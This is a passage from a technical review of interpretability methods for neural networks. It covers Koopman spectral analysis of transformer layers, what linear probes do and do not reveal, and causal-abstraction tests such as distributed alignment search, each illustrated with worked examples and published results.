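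4. Use its eigenvalues and eigenvectors as estimates of the system's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions.

With a closed dictionary, exact measurements and enough variety in the data, the estimates are exactly right. Now suppose we leave out x₁² and use only {x₁, x₂}. The fit still finds 0.9 for x₁. But predicting x₂ requires the term 0.31x₁², which no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can supply. Least squares makes up for this by adjusting the weight on x₂. If x₁ is symmetric about zero, whatever the value of x₂, the weight becomes

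0.5 + 0.31c, where c = E[x₁²x₂] / E[x₂²]

and E stands for the average over the data. This weight is also the second eigenvalue. The table shows three samples in which x₁ is 1 or −1 equally often, independently of x₂.

| Values of x₂ in the sample | c | Second eigenvalue | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 60% of cases, −1 in 40% | 0.2 | 0.562 | 0.30 |
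| Always 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Every row uses the same system with different starting points. Two of the samples happen to give genuine eigenvalues, but different ones. The value 0.562 is spurious, because eigenfunctions built from powers of x₁ and x₂ have eigenvalues that are products of powers of 0.9 and 0.5, and the nearest of these are 0.59 and 0.53. More data of the same kind would only give us 0.562 more precisely.

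### Catching spurious eigenvalues

EDMD's output doesn't show which eigenvalues are spurious. Chen, Mezić and Tang (*Beyond Invariant Dictionary*, 2026) demonstrate this with a dictionary of ten eigenfunctions and eight other functions that don't belong to a closed set. EDMD returned the ten correct eigenvalues and eight spurious ones. In another test, they used 15 of the 19 functions needed to close a dictionary. Nine eigenvalues were correct and six were spurious, two of them very close to correct ones.

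One remedy is to test each candidate against the data. In *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (2021), Colbrook and Townsend take a candidate eigenfunction g with eigenvalue λ and calculate

residual² = E|g(next state) − λg(present state)|² / E|g(present state)|².

The residual is zero if g really is multiplied by λ at every step. Calculating it takes no data beyond what EDMD already uses.

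The last column of the table gives the residual for x₂, the candidate eigenfunction in all three samples. In the second row, x₂ goes from 1 to 0.81 or from −1 to −0.19, while the fit predicts 0.562 and −0.562. The typical error is 30% of the size of x₂, so we should reject the candidate. In the first row, the fit gives a correct eigenvalue, 0.5, but x₂ fails the test too, because the eigenfunction with that eigenvalue is x₂ − x₁². In the third row, x₂ passes even though it isn't an eigenfunction of the whole system. Every state in that sample lies on the curve x₂ = x₁², which the system never leaves, and on this curve x₂ shrinks by 19% at each step. So the residual tests a candidate only on the kinds of states that appear in the data.

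Chen and colleagues instead change the fit. They keep only the functions in the span that are also next-step values of functions in the span, and project onto those before calculating eigenvalues. In 1,000 repetitions of the test with 15 functions, this method never produced a detectable spurious eigenvalue. The count doesn't include correct eigenvalues the method may have missed.

Enlarging the dictionary does not reliably solve the problem, because the dictionary must also express the next value of each new function. Mezić and colleagues illustrate this with a system much like the one above. With the dictionary {1, x₁, x₂, x₁²}, the worst relative error in predicting any function in the span was 4.8%. Adding x₂² raised it to 82.3%. This worst-case error depends only on the span, whereas the ordinary training error of EDMD can change when we write the same span in another basis.

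Another option is to learn the dictionary. In *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017), Li, Dietrich and colleagues train a neural network to choose functions whose next values are easy to predict. Making every function zero would trivially achieve this, so they include some fixed functions that training can't change.

A useful closed dictionary may not exist. The constant function 1 always forms a closed dictionary by itself, but it contains no information about the system. Colbrook and Townsend point out that some systems have no other finite closed dictionary, and that where one exists, it may leave out the behaviour we care about.

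### Which functions count?

Whether 0.562 is an eigenvalue of the system depends on which functions we allow. We judged it spurious by considering only powers of x₁ and x₂. But |x₁|ˢ is also an eigenfunction for any positive number s, with eigenvalue 0.9ˢ. If we allow such functions, 0.562 is an eigenvalue (with s ≈ 5.47), and so is every other number between 0 and 1. The candidate in the table is still wrong, because x₂ does not shrink at this rate.

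This is a general problem. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) shows that an eigenvalue can influence the computed results even when its eigenfunction lies outside the chosen set of functions, which makes it hard to say what the "true" list of eigenvalues is. Chen and colleagues describe an oscillator with an unstable resting point and a stable cycle. Its equations yield one list of eigenvalues for the resting point and another for the cycle, depending on the region and the functions considered.

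### Treating layers as moments in time

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, apply these ideas to transformers. The state x is the residual stream at one position in the text, and each layer is a step in time. The attention layers bring in information from other positions, so Dhor and Chen treat their contribution as an outside input, u. Leaving out normalisation, the rule for one layer is

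next x = x + u + MLP(x + u).

They choose a dictionary Ψ of functions of x and use a version of EDMD to fit

Ψ(next x) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu.

They call the list of A's eigenvalues the spectrum.

A transformer's layers have different weights, so no single rule repeats from layer to layer. Dhor and Chen therefore fit each layer separately, and find that the spectra of neighbouring layers typically differ by 3 to 12 times as much as sampling error would explain. An eigenvalue from one of these fits describes how a quantity changes in that layer, rather than its long-term rate of growth or decay.

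The comparison also requires using the same functions before and after the layer. The residual stream makes this reasonable, because all the layers add to the same vector. In a ReLU network without a residual stream, the scale of the units is arbitrary. If the dictionary consisted of the units themselves, doubling every unit's activation in one layer would double the eigenvalues for the step into that layer.

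### What the theorems guarantee

Dhor and Chen prove that a closed dictionary has exactly one matrix A, once we average over the attention inputs, and that its eigenvalues don't depend on the basis. Their main theorem is that the error in estimating these eigenvalues from M samples is at most proportional to 1/√M, provided that M is large enough, the attention inputs vary in every direction and extreme values are rare.

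The proof has three steps. First, the averages used in the least-squares fit have errors of about 1/√M. Second, the fitted matrix has errors of the same order, as long as no function in the dictionary is nearly redundant. Third, a small error in a matrix changes its eigenvalues by at most a limited multiple of that error, and the multiple is larger when some eigenvectors are nearly parallel. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on the 1/√M rate.

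Dhor and Chen say this guarantee is stronger than those for ICA or SAEs, because only the order of the eigenvalues remains ambiguous. That is true, but partly because a list of eigenvalues contains less than a dictionary does, with no directions whose sign or scale could be ambiguous.

A basis also requires the eigenvectors, which are much harder to estimate. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny error in the matrix can mix their eigenvectors. In the GPT-2 small fits, the closest eigenvalues were only about 0.003 apart. The paper's formulas require about 10 million samples to guarantee the eigenvalues and 60 million billion to guarantee the eigenvectors. The largest GPT-2 fit used 400,000. Both estimates are rough because the formulas contain an unknown constant, but guaranteeing the eigenvectors is still far from feasible. Fewer samples might be enough in practice.

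### Convergence on three models

Nobody knows the true A for a real transformer, so Dhor and Chen check whether the estimates agree with each other. They split the text in two, fit a matrix to each half, match the eigenvalues and record the largest difference. If the error falls as 1/√M, the difference should too, so four times as much data should halve it.

Their main dictionary has 32 functions, made up of principal components of the activations and random waves (sines and cosines of random combinations of the activations). For comparison, they used 32 random directions. The closure error in the table is the part of the next layer's values that the fit does not predict, as a fraction of the overall size of those values.

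| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, main dictionary | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
| Exponent, random directions | −0.290 | −0.240 | −0.406 |
| Closure error, main dictionary | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Closure error, random directions | 0.350 | 0.447 | 0.382 |

Only Qwen reached the predicted rate. An exponent of −0.286 means that four times as much data reduced the difference by a third instead of the predicted half. Even for Qwen, the median eigenvalue difference shrank more slowly than the largest, with an exponent of −0.338. Dhor and Chen rule out related passages of text as the cause of the shortfall on GPT-2, and extreme values as a general explanation. They suspect that there were too few samples for dictionaries of this size.

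Agreement between halves shows that an estimate is repeatable, but not that it is a genuine eigenvalue. In the worked example with c = 0.2, the two halves would agree more and more closely on 0.562 as the sample grew. The random directions are linear functions of the state, so they can't form a closed dictionary for a nonlinear layer, yet on GPT-2 their eigenvalues converged as fast as those of the main dictionary.

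The main dictionary isn't closed either, since its predictions are off by 15–30%. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that the resulting bias doesn't disappear with more data. They report the closure error for each dictionary as a whole, but a residual for each eigenvalue, like the one Colbrook and Townsend calculate, would help show which eigenvalues we can trust.

One result does seem to connect an eigenvalue to something measurable, the growth in the length of the residual stream vector from layer to layer. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of this length to the dictionary, the largest eigenvalue came within 3% of the measured growth factor for all three models. It is not clear why. If a length grows by a constant factor, its logarithm increases by a constant amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. The length itself would have an eigenvalue equal to the growth factor. The match may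 come from other functions in the dictionary that grow along with the vector.

### The choice of span

Even when a dictionary is exactly closed, the eigenvalues depend on its span. In the worked example, {x₁} gives 0.9, {x₁, x₁²} gives 0.9 and 0.81, and {x₁, x₂, x₁²} gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. All three dictionaries are closed and all three lists are correct, but our choice of functions determined which eigenvalues appeared. *Intrinsic Structure* accordingly attributes the spectrum to the network and the span together in its theorem, but in its abstract it goes further and calls the spectrum a property of the model.

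For real transformers, the analyst chooses the functions, how many to use, the layer, the text and how to treat attention. Dhor and Chen treat the attention input, u, as external, although attention partly computes it from the same residual stream. When they removed the part of u predictable from the dictionary, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the difference between halves. They report both versions and call the choice between them the sharpest open question in their framework.

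The wavelength of the random waves suited the smaller models, but at the deepest Qwen layer tested, the spectrum was several times less repeatable than elsewhere. Dhor and Chen decided not to adjust the wavelength, because tuning a dictionary until the expected result appears would make the result depend on the analyst again. That was sensible, but they had also chosen the original wavelength.

### Do the modes explain behaviour?

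Each eigenvalue has a direction in the residual stream, called a Koopman mode. Dhor and Chen tested whether these modes help explain a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", the model usually predicts "Anna". They removed directions from layer 9 and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell.

| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
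|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The modes matter more than random directions, but much less than principal components. They also did not pick out the attention heads that earlier research had linked to this behaviour. Even a set of 96 of the 128 modes scored only 0.26 for alignment with the most important group of heads, compared with 0.125 for random directions and a target of 0.8.

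The choice of modes was not repeatable either. The researchers selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the behaviour, then repeated the analysis with different text. The median agreement between the two sets was only 0.290, where identical sets would score 1. They compared the spans of the sets, so differences in order or scale can't explain the low score. The list of eigenvalues can therefore be stable even when the modes identified as producing a behaviour change with the text.

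Dhor and Chen prove that Koopman modes and principal components generally can't be the same directions. Principal components are always perpendicular to one another, while the eigenvectors of A don't have to be. In the worked example, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.81 are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are 45° apart, so no set of perpendicular directions can include both. On all three transformers, the eigenvectors were far from perpendicular.

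The theorem doesn't predict which set will affect behaviour more. Principal components capture where activations vary most at one layer, which may give them an advantage when we intervene at that layer. To test this, the researchers used each set to predict the residual stream at later layers. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the best possible directions and random ones, the advantage of principal components fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, but the modes never did better.

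### Closure and sparse autoencoders

Dhor and Chen also propose a reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Nothing in SAE training requires the features to form a closed dictionary. They conclude that the disagreement is "structural" and that tuning will not remove it.

This doesn't follow from their theorem, which shows that we can identify a dictionary's eigenvalues if the dictionary is closed and meets the other conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to dictionaries that aren't closed, so it doesn't rule out identifying their eigenvalues.

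The argument also draws conclusions about features from eigenvalues, but closure does not determine the features. The dictionaries {x₁, x₂, x₁²} and {x₁, x₂ + x₁², x₂ − x₁²} are both closed and have the same eigenvalues, but x₁ is the only function they share. Two SAEs could differ in the same way. Features can also be identifiable without closure. Hillar and Sommer's theorem shows that sparse features can be recovered from the data without any condition on the next layer.

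There is some evidence that SAE features are further from closure than other dictionaries. With 32 features from each SAE, the closure errors were 0.636, 0.544 and 0.524 for the three models, worse than for random directions. But these SAEs have between 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the result depends on which 32 the researchers pick. Picking the most frequently active features gave about twice the closure error of the main dictionary, while picking those whose activity varied most gave 0.70 times its error. Before running the full comparison, Dhor and Chen predicted that SAE features would do worst and the main dictionary best in at least 80% of cases, but this happened in 49%.

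A test on 32 features can't show whether the whole SAE is closed, because part of a closed dictionary can fail the test, as {x₁, x₂} does in the worked example.

A better test is to penalize closure error during training and see what changes. Dhor and Chen did this with TopK SAEs on GPT-2, using 3,072 features and three seeds. They kept 32 features active per input throughout.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
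|---|---|---|
| Closure error | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Difference in eigenvalues between halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Variation the SAE fails to explain | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Share of features still in use | 77% | 58% |
| Similarity of features between seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The eigenvalues became 41% more repeatable, but the features became less similar across seeds. If features differed across seeds mainly because the dictionary lacked closure, bringing it closer to closure should have made them more similar.

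Even the link between closure and stable eigenvalues is uncertain. In ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, adding the closure penalty at its selected strength made the eigenvalues 22% more repeatable, even though the closure error rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.435. A very strong closure penalty caused TopK training to collapse, leaving only 4% of the features in use. Features that are always zero are easy to predict, so this collapse resembles the trivial solution that Li and colleagues had to prevent.

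### Comparing models by their eigenvalues

If the spectrum is a property of the network, we might use it to compare models. Dhor and Chen propose calling two models different if their eigenvalues differ by more than a single model's eigenvalues differ between two halves of the data. As a control, they included three copies of Pythia-160M trained on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds.

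Dhor and Chen's test found a difference between every pair of unrelated models, at all three depths they examined. But it also found a difference between the Pythia copies in all nine comparisons, and even the closest pair differed by 4.64 times the threshold. They conclude that the test fails to recognise models that have learned the same structure. They attribute this to the dictionaries, which they fitted separately to each model and which aren't closed, so the comparison has a bias that more data won't remove.

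Alternatively, the copies may really have different eigenvalues. They were trained from different seeds, and a property of each network need not be the same in all of them. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The distances do carry some information, since copies tended to be closer to each other than unrelated models were. When a random pair of copies was compared with a random pair of unrelated models, the copies were closer 75% of the time using the largest difference between eigenvalues, and 84% of the time using a measure less sensitive to extremes. A practical test would have to compare the distance between two models with the usual distance between copies trained from different seeds.

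### Identifiable but not legible

Dhor and Chen summarise their findings as "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". Their identifiable object is the Koopman spectrum, and their evidence about legibility comes mainly from comparing Koopman modes with principal components. But principal components are identifiable too, apart from their signs. The experiments show that one repeatable set of directions affects a behaviour more than another. They don't show that it is easier to understand, because nobody tried to interpret either set.

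The eigenvalues themselves are hard to interpret for a simpler reason, which is that an eigenvalue measures how much a quantity grows or shrinks but doesn't identify the quantity. Suppose that at a certain layer of one model, information about the subject of a sentence shrinks by 10% and information about the tense shrinks by half, while in another model these amounts are swapped. Both models have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so we can tell them apart only by their eigenfunctions.

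This limits how far Dhor and Chen's theorem can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Such an argument may depend on the claim that a particular mechanism causes a behaviour, and Dhor and Chen say their theorem can certify that the mechanism belongs to the model and not to the method that found it. But the theorem certifies only a list of eigenvalues, for a chosen span that has to be closed. To name a mechanism, we would also need to know which modes produce the behaviour, and this changed when Dhor and Chen repeated the analysis with different text.

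## What does the direction found by a probe depend on?

Researchers use ICA, SAEs and Koopman methods to look for structure in activations without labels. When they use a probe, they start from a question, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and look for the direction in the activations that best predicts the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an early example. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of a network to see how easily they could read the right answer to the network's task from each layer's activations.

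### Training and reading a probe

A linear probe for grammatical number takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many sentences and record the activation vector h at one layer and position.
2. Label each vector 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The usual method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability and makes the correct labels as likely as possible.
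4. Measure the accuracy on new sentences.

The list w has one weight for each coordinate of h, so we can also read it as a direction. Its length doesn't matter, because multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any classification.

High accuracy means that grammatical number is linearly decodable at that layer. A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the information is present. Suppose the plural activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the singular ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two classes, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for the plurals and −1 for the singulars.

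### When the basis doesn't matter

If we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix A, we can keep all the scores unchanged by replacing w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

If we double the first coordinate, we can halve the probe's weight on it and get the same predictions. Every probe in the old coordinates has such a counterpart in the new ones, so training finds an equally good probe in either. Someone training a probe therefore doesn't need to know which axes are special, unlike someone who inspects neurons one at a time.

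This argument fails if training also penalises large weights, as it usually does. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, with infinitely many choices of w. Researchers therefore often add a multiple of |w|² to the loss, which favours short weight vectors. But a change of coordinates can change which weight vectors are short. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that only changes that preserve distances, such as rotations, leave the penalised result unaffected.

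Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same scores, and the penalty selects the last because it is the shortest. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the shortest weights that give those scores are in the ratio 10 to 1. The first coordinate is also 10 times larger, so it contributes 100 times as much to the score as the second. Both probes classify all the training sentences correctly. But if a new sentence has 1 in one original coordinate and −1 in the other, the original probe gives it a score of 0, while the new one classifies it by the sign of the first coordinate.

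In the residual stream, normalisation already restricts changes of basis to rotations, so the penalty adds no further ambiguity. But a penalised probe on an attention head's queries or keys depends on coordinates that are largely arbitrary. The analyst can avoid this by first whitening the activations (removing correlations and setting every variance to 1), as ICA usually does. Only a rotation is then undetermined, and rotations don't change the penalty. However, whitening depends on the text that produced the activations, so the probe's direction now depends on the analyst's choice of text.

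The penalty also favours directions in which activations vary a lot, because these need smaller weights. Such directions aren't necessarily more important to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its final layer read both in the same way. The simple property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the complicated one only about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the complicated property first, so the variance depends partly on the order in which the network learned the properties.

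### Two directions for one concept

Even in fixed coordinates, two reasonable methods can find different directions for the same concept. Suppose activations have two coordinates. On average, plural subjects score one unit higher than singular ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so the difference between the class means is (1, 0). Within each class, the coordinates are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8.

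The second coordinate contains no information about number by itself, but it helps us interpret the first. If both are high, the reason may be whatever makes them vary together, rather than a plural subject. The best linear classifier corrects for this by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and the correlation:

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22).

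This is the direction (1, −0.8), which is 39° from (1, 0). If the classes are equally common, it classifies 80% of activations correctly, compared with 69% for the difference of means.

The difference of means describes how the average activation changes between singular and plural subjects, while the probe's weights give the direction that best separates the two. If we added the probe's direction to an activation to make it "more plural", we would also lower the second coordinate, even though singular and plural subjects don't differ in it.

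Even without noise, the direction a probe finds can differ from the direction the feature adds to the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions are not perpendicular. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). To detect "cat" without interference from "happy", a probe must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Its direction is therefore (0.8, −0.6), which is about 37° from the direction of "cat".

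Similar gaps between directions also occur in large models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two ways of classifying a language model's failures on medical tasks into three kinds, one using probe weights and the other using vectors that contrast groups of activations. The two were almost equally accurate, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but their directions were 57° to 77° apart.

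The direction also depends on the choice of examples. If another collection of sentences had a correlation of −0.8 but the same difference of means as the worked example, the best classifier for the same network would point along (1, 0.8), 77° away from the original one.

Labels can also be ambiguous. If the subject is always the noun nearest the verb in the training sentences, as in "The keys are here", then the labels "the subject is plural" and "the noun nearest the verb is plural" always match and produce the same probe. Only sentences like "The key to the cabinets is here", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural, can separate the two. Training examples for lying probes need to be chosen with similar care.

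### Angles need an inner product

The 39° angle also depends on the coordinates we started with. The table shows the same two directions in other coordinates.

| Coordinates | Difference of means | Probe weights | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) | 39° |
| First coordinate doubled | (2, 0) | (0.5, −0.8) | 58° |
| Whitened within each class | (1.49, −0.75) | (0.54, −0.27) | 0° |

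The angle changes because the two vectors transform differently when we change coordinates. A difference of means is a displacement between activations, so we multiply it by A, but we multiply probe weights by A⁻ᵀ. Researchers often treat the two as interchangeable because both are lists with the same number of entries. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion between them works in every coordinate system. To compare them, we have to choose an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary one is u·v, but uᵀMv is equally valid for any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

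The same choice affects comparisons between concepts, such as whether the directions for number and tense are nearly perpendicular. Rotating the residual stream leaves ordinary angles unchanged, so the angle between two such directions is well defined, but it doesn't necessarily measure how closely the concepts are related.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes deriving an inner product from the model's outputs. A language model gives each word y in its vocabulary an output vector γ(y), and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation vector. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it can't favour one inner product over another.

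Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement, that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. If that matrix were the Σ of the worked example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 1) would count as perpendicular, although they are ordinarily 51° apart.

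These conditions don't fully determine the inner product. In a space with d dimensions, d positive numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using the average difference between word pairs such as "king" and "queen" as each concept's direction. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, and many of the exceptions involved related concepts, such as different pairs of languages. The French–Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male–female direction did not. When they converted the male–female direction into a displacement and added it to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

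Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that this inner product makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It whitens the output vectors, which spreads them out, and most directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their paper, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports the same pattern for the opposites joy and sadness, for arbitrary groups of words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and even for untrained output vectors.

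So near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that this inner product reflects meaning. The results on Wikipedia text and "queen" are better evidence that the concept directions are useful, but they don't rule out that another inner product would work as well. The method also applies only to the final layer and to concepts that pairs of single words can express, such as grammatical number ("key" and "keys"). Many abstract concepts can't be expressed this way.

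### Decodable or used?

A probe can accurately detect information that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing, which later layers may ignore. Joshi and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows only that a concept can be decoded at a layer, not that the layer computes it.

The probe may also compute some of the answer itself. Activations are computed from the input, so a powerful enough probe could in principle learn to extract from them almost anything that the input determines. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always belong to class 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised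 them. A probe is more informative if it does much better on the real task than on the control.

Control tasks still don't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing. They removed whatever a linear probe could use to detect a property, then checked whether the model's predictions changed. Properties that were easy to decode weren't necessarily important to the predictions.

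*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to how BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical number to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. BERT relied on a linear encoding of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs. The direction a probe finds for "plural" can therefore depend on whether the examples come from nouns or verbs.

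Decoding can often mislead, because a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

Doing better than guessing can be too low a standard for a probe, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the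 random copies. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only at the middle layers.

The other layers may still contain the information, since even random layers keep different words apart, as the SAE experiments showed. The comparison with random copies estimates how much training has added.

Comparing trained layers with random ones can also show that the trained layers contribute something. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variation using only the vectors that Pythia-160M assigns to words at the start. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights, but rose slightly after they passed through the trained layers. By the end, the probes did clearly better with the trained layers than with the random ones.

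Similar problems affect studies of models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Researchers had decoded the vectors of one such model, Coconut, and found what looked like a systematic search through a graph. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) found the same pattern in a control model that didn't feed these vectors back into itself, although the feedback was supposed to produce the search. Removing Coconut's hidden reasoning steps lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on graph problems, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Whether the model needs these steps therefore depends on the task, and researchers can't determine it by decoding them.

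A linear probe fitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions in any basis, but the direction it finds depends on the labels, examples and fitting rule the analyst chose. Probing works well for testing whether a layer distinguishes singular from plural. It doesn't help to find the features a network uses, because any linearly decodable property has a probe direction, whether or not the network uses that property.

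## Can experiments on the activations settle which description is right?

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and see how the output responds. If a direction encodes whether the subject is plural, replacing its value with the one from a sentence with a singular subject should make the network produce a singular verb. This is a harder test than probing because we have to use the description to predict what the network will do, often in states that no ordinary input produces.

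### Swapping part of a computation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.

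A network could give the right answers without working this way. An interchange intervention tests whether it does:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (C, D, E, E), and record the activations that supposedly hold the result for the left pair.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (A, A, B, B), but put the recorded activations in place of the base input's own.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

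In the algorithm, the swap changes the left result from "same" to "different" and leaves the right result at "same", so the output changes from true to false. The network's output should change too. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. On this task, guessing gives 50%. If they agree after every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: it leaves out detail but gets the causes and effects right. Whether they agree depends on the chosen alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network.

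### Why the algorithm needed a rotation

Geiger and colleagues first show the problem in a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others, so the network is always right.

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm changes x₁ to 1 and outputs "true". In the network, swapping in the source's h₁ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is still "false", so the guess is wrong. The hidden vector is the input rotated by 20°. If we instead undo that rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

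In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Rotate the layer's activations for a base and a source input, swap the dimensions for one or more variables, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how far its output is from the algorithm's.
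4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to reduce this difference, and repeat with other inputs.

They applied it to a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. The table gives the interchange accuracy for the algorithm that computes both pairs.

| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation, 8 of 16 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
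| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Best result from a search over groups of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The scores are for the same inputs used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. Even so, the gap in the first layer is large. This layer applies ReLU to each neuron, so its arithmetic privileges the neuron axes, but the algorithm's variables do not align with them.

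The learned rotation is not a privileged basis either, because each swap replaces everything in an eight-dimensional subspace, and rotating the axes within it doesn't change the result. A perfect score therefore identifies at most a subspace for each variable.

Such an experiment may not even settle what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a perfect match for an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other. But they could also split the same subspace into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.97. The network might have stored both words there and worked out the relation later. In the equality network, a similar attempt to find the first object's identity within the subspace for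 the left pair's result did no better than guessing.

### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

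- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the kind researchers make in practice. Its conditions are fairly mild for language models, though a ReLU layer can violate the second one by mapping different vectors to the same output.

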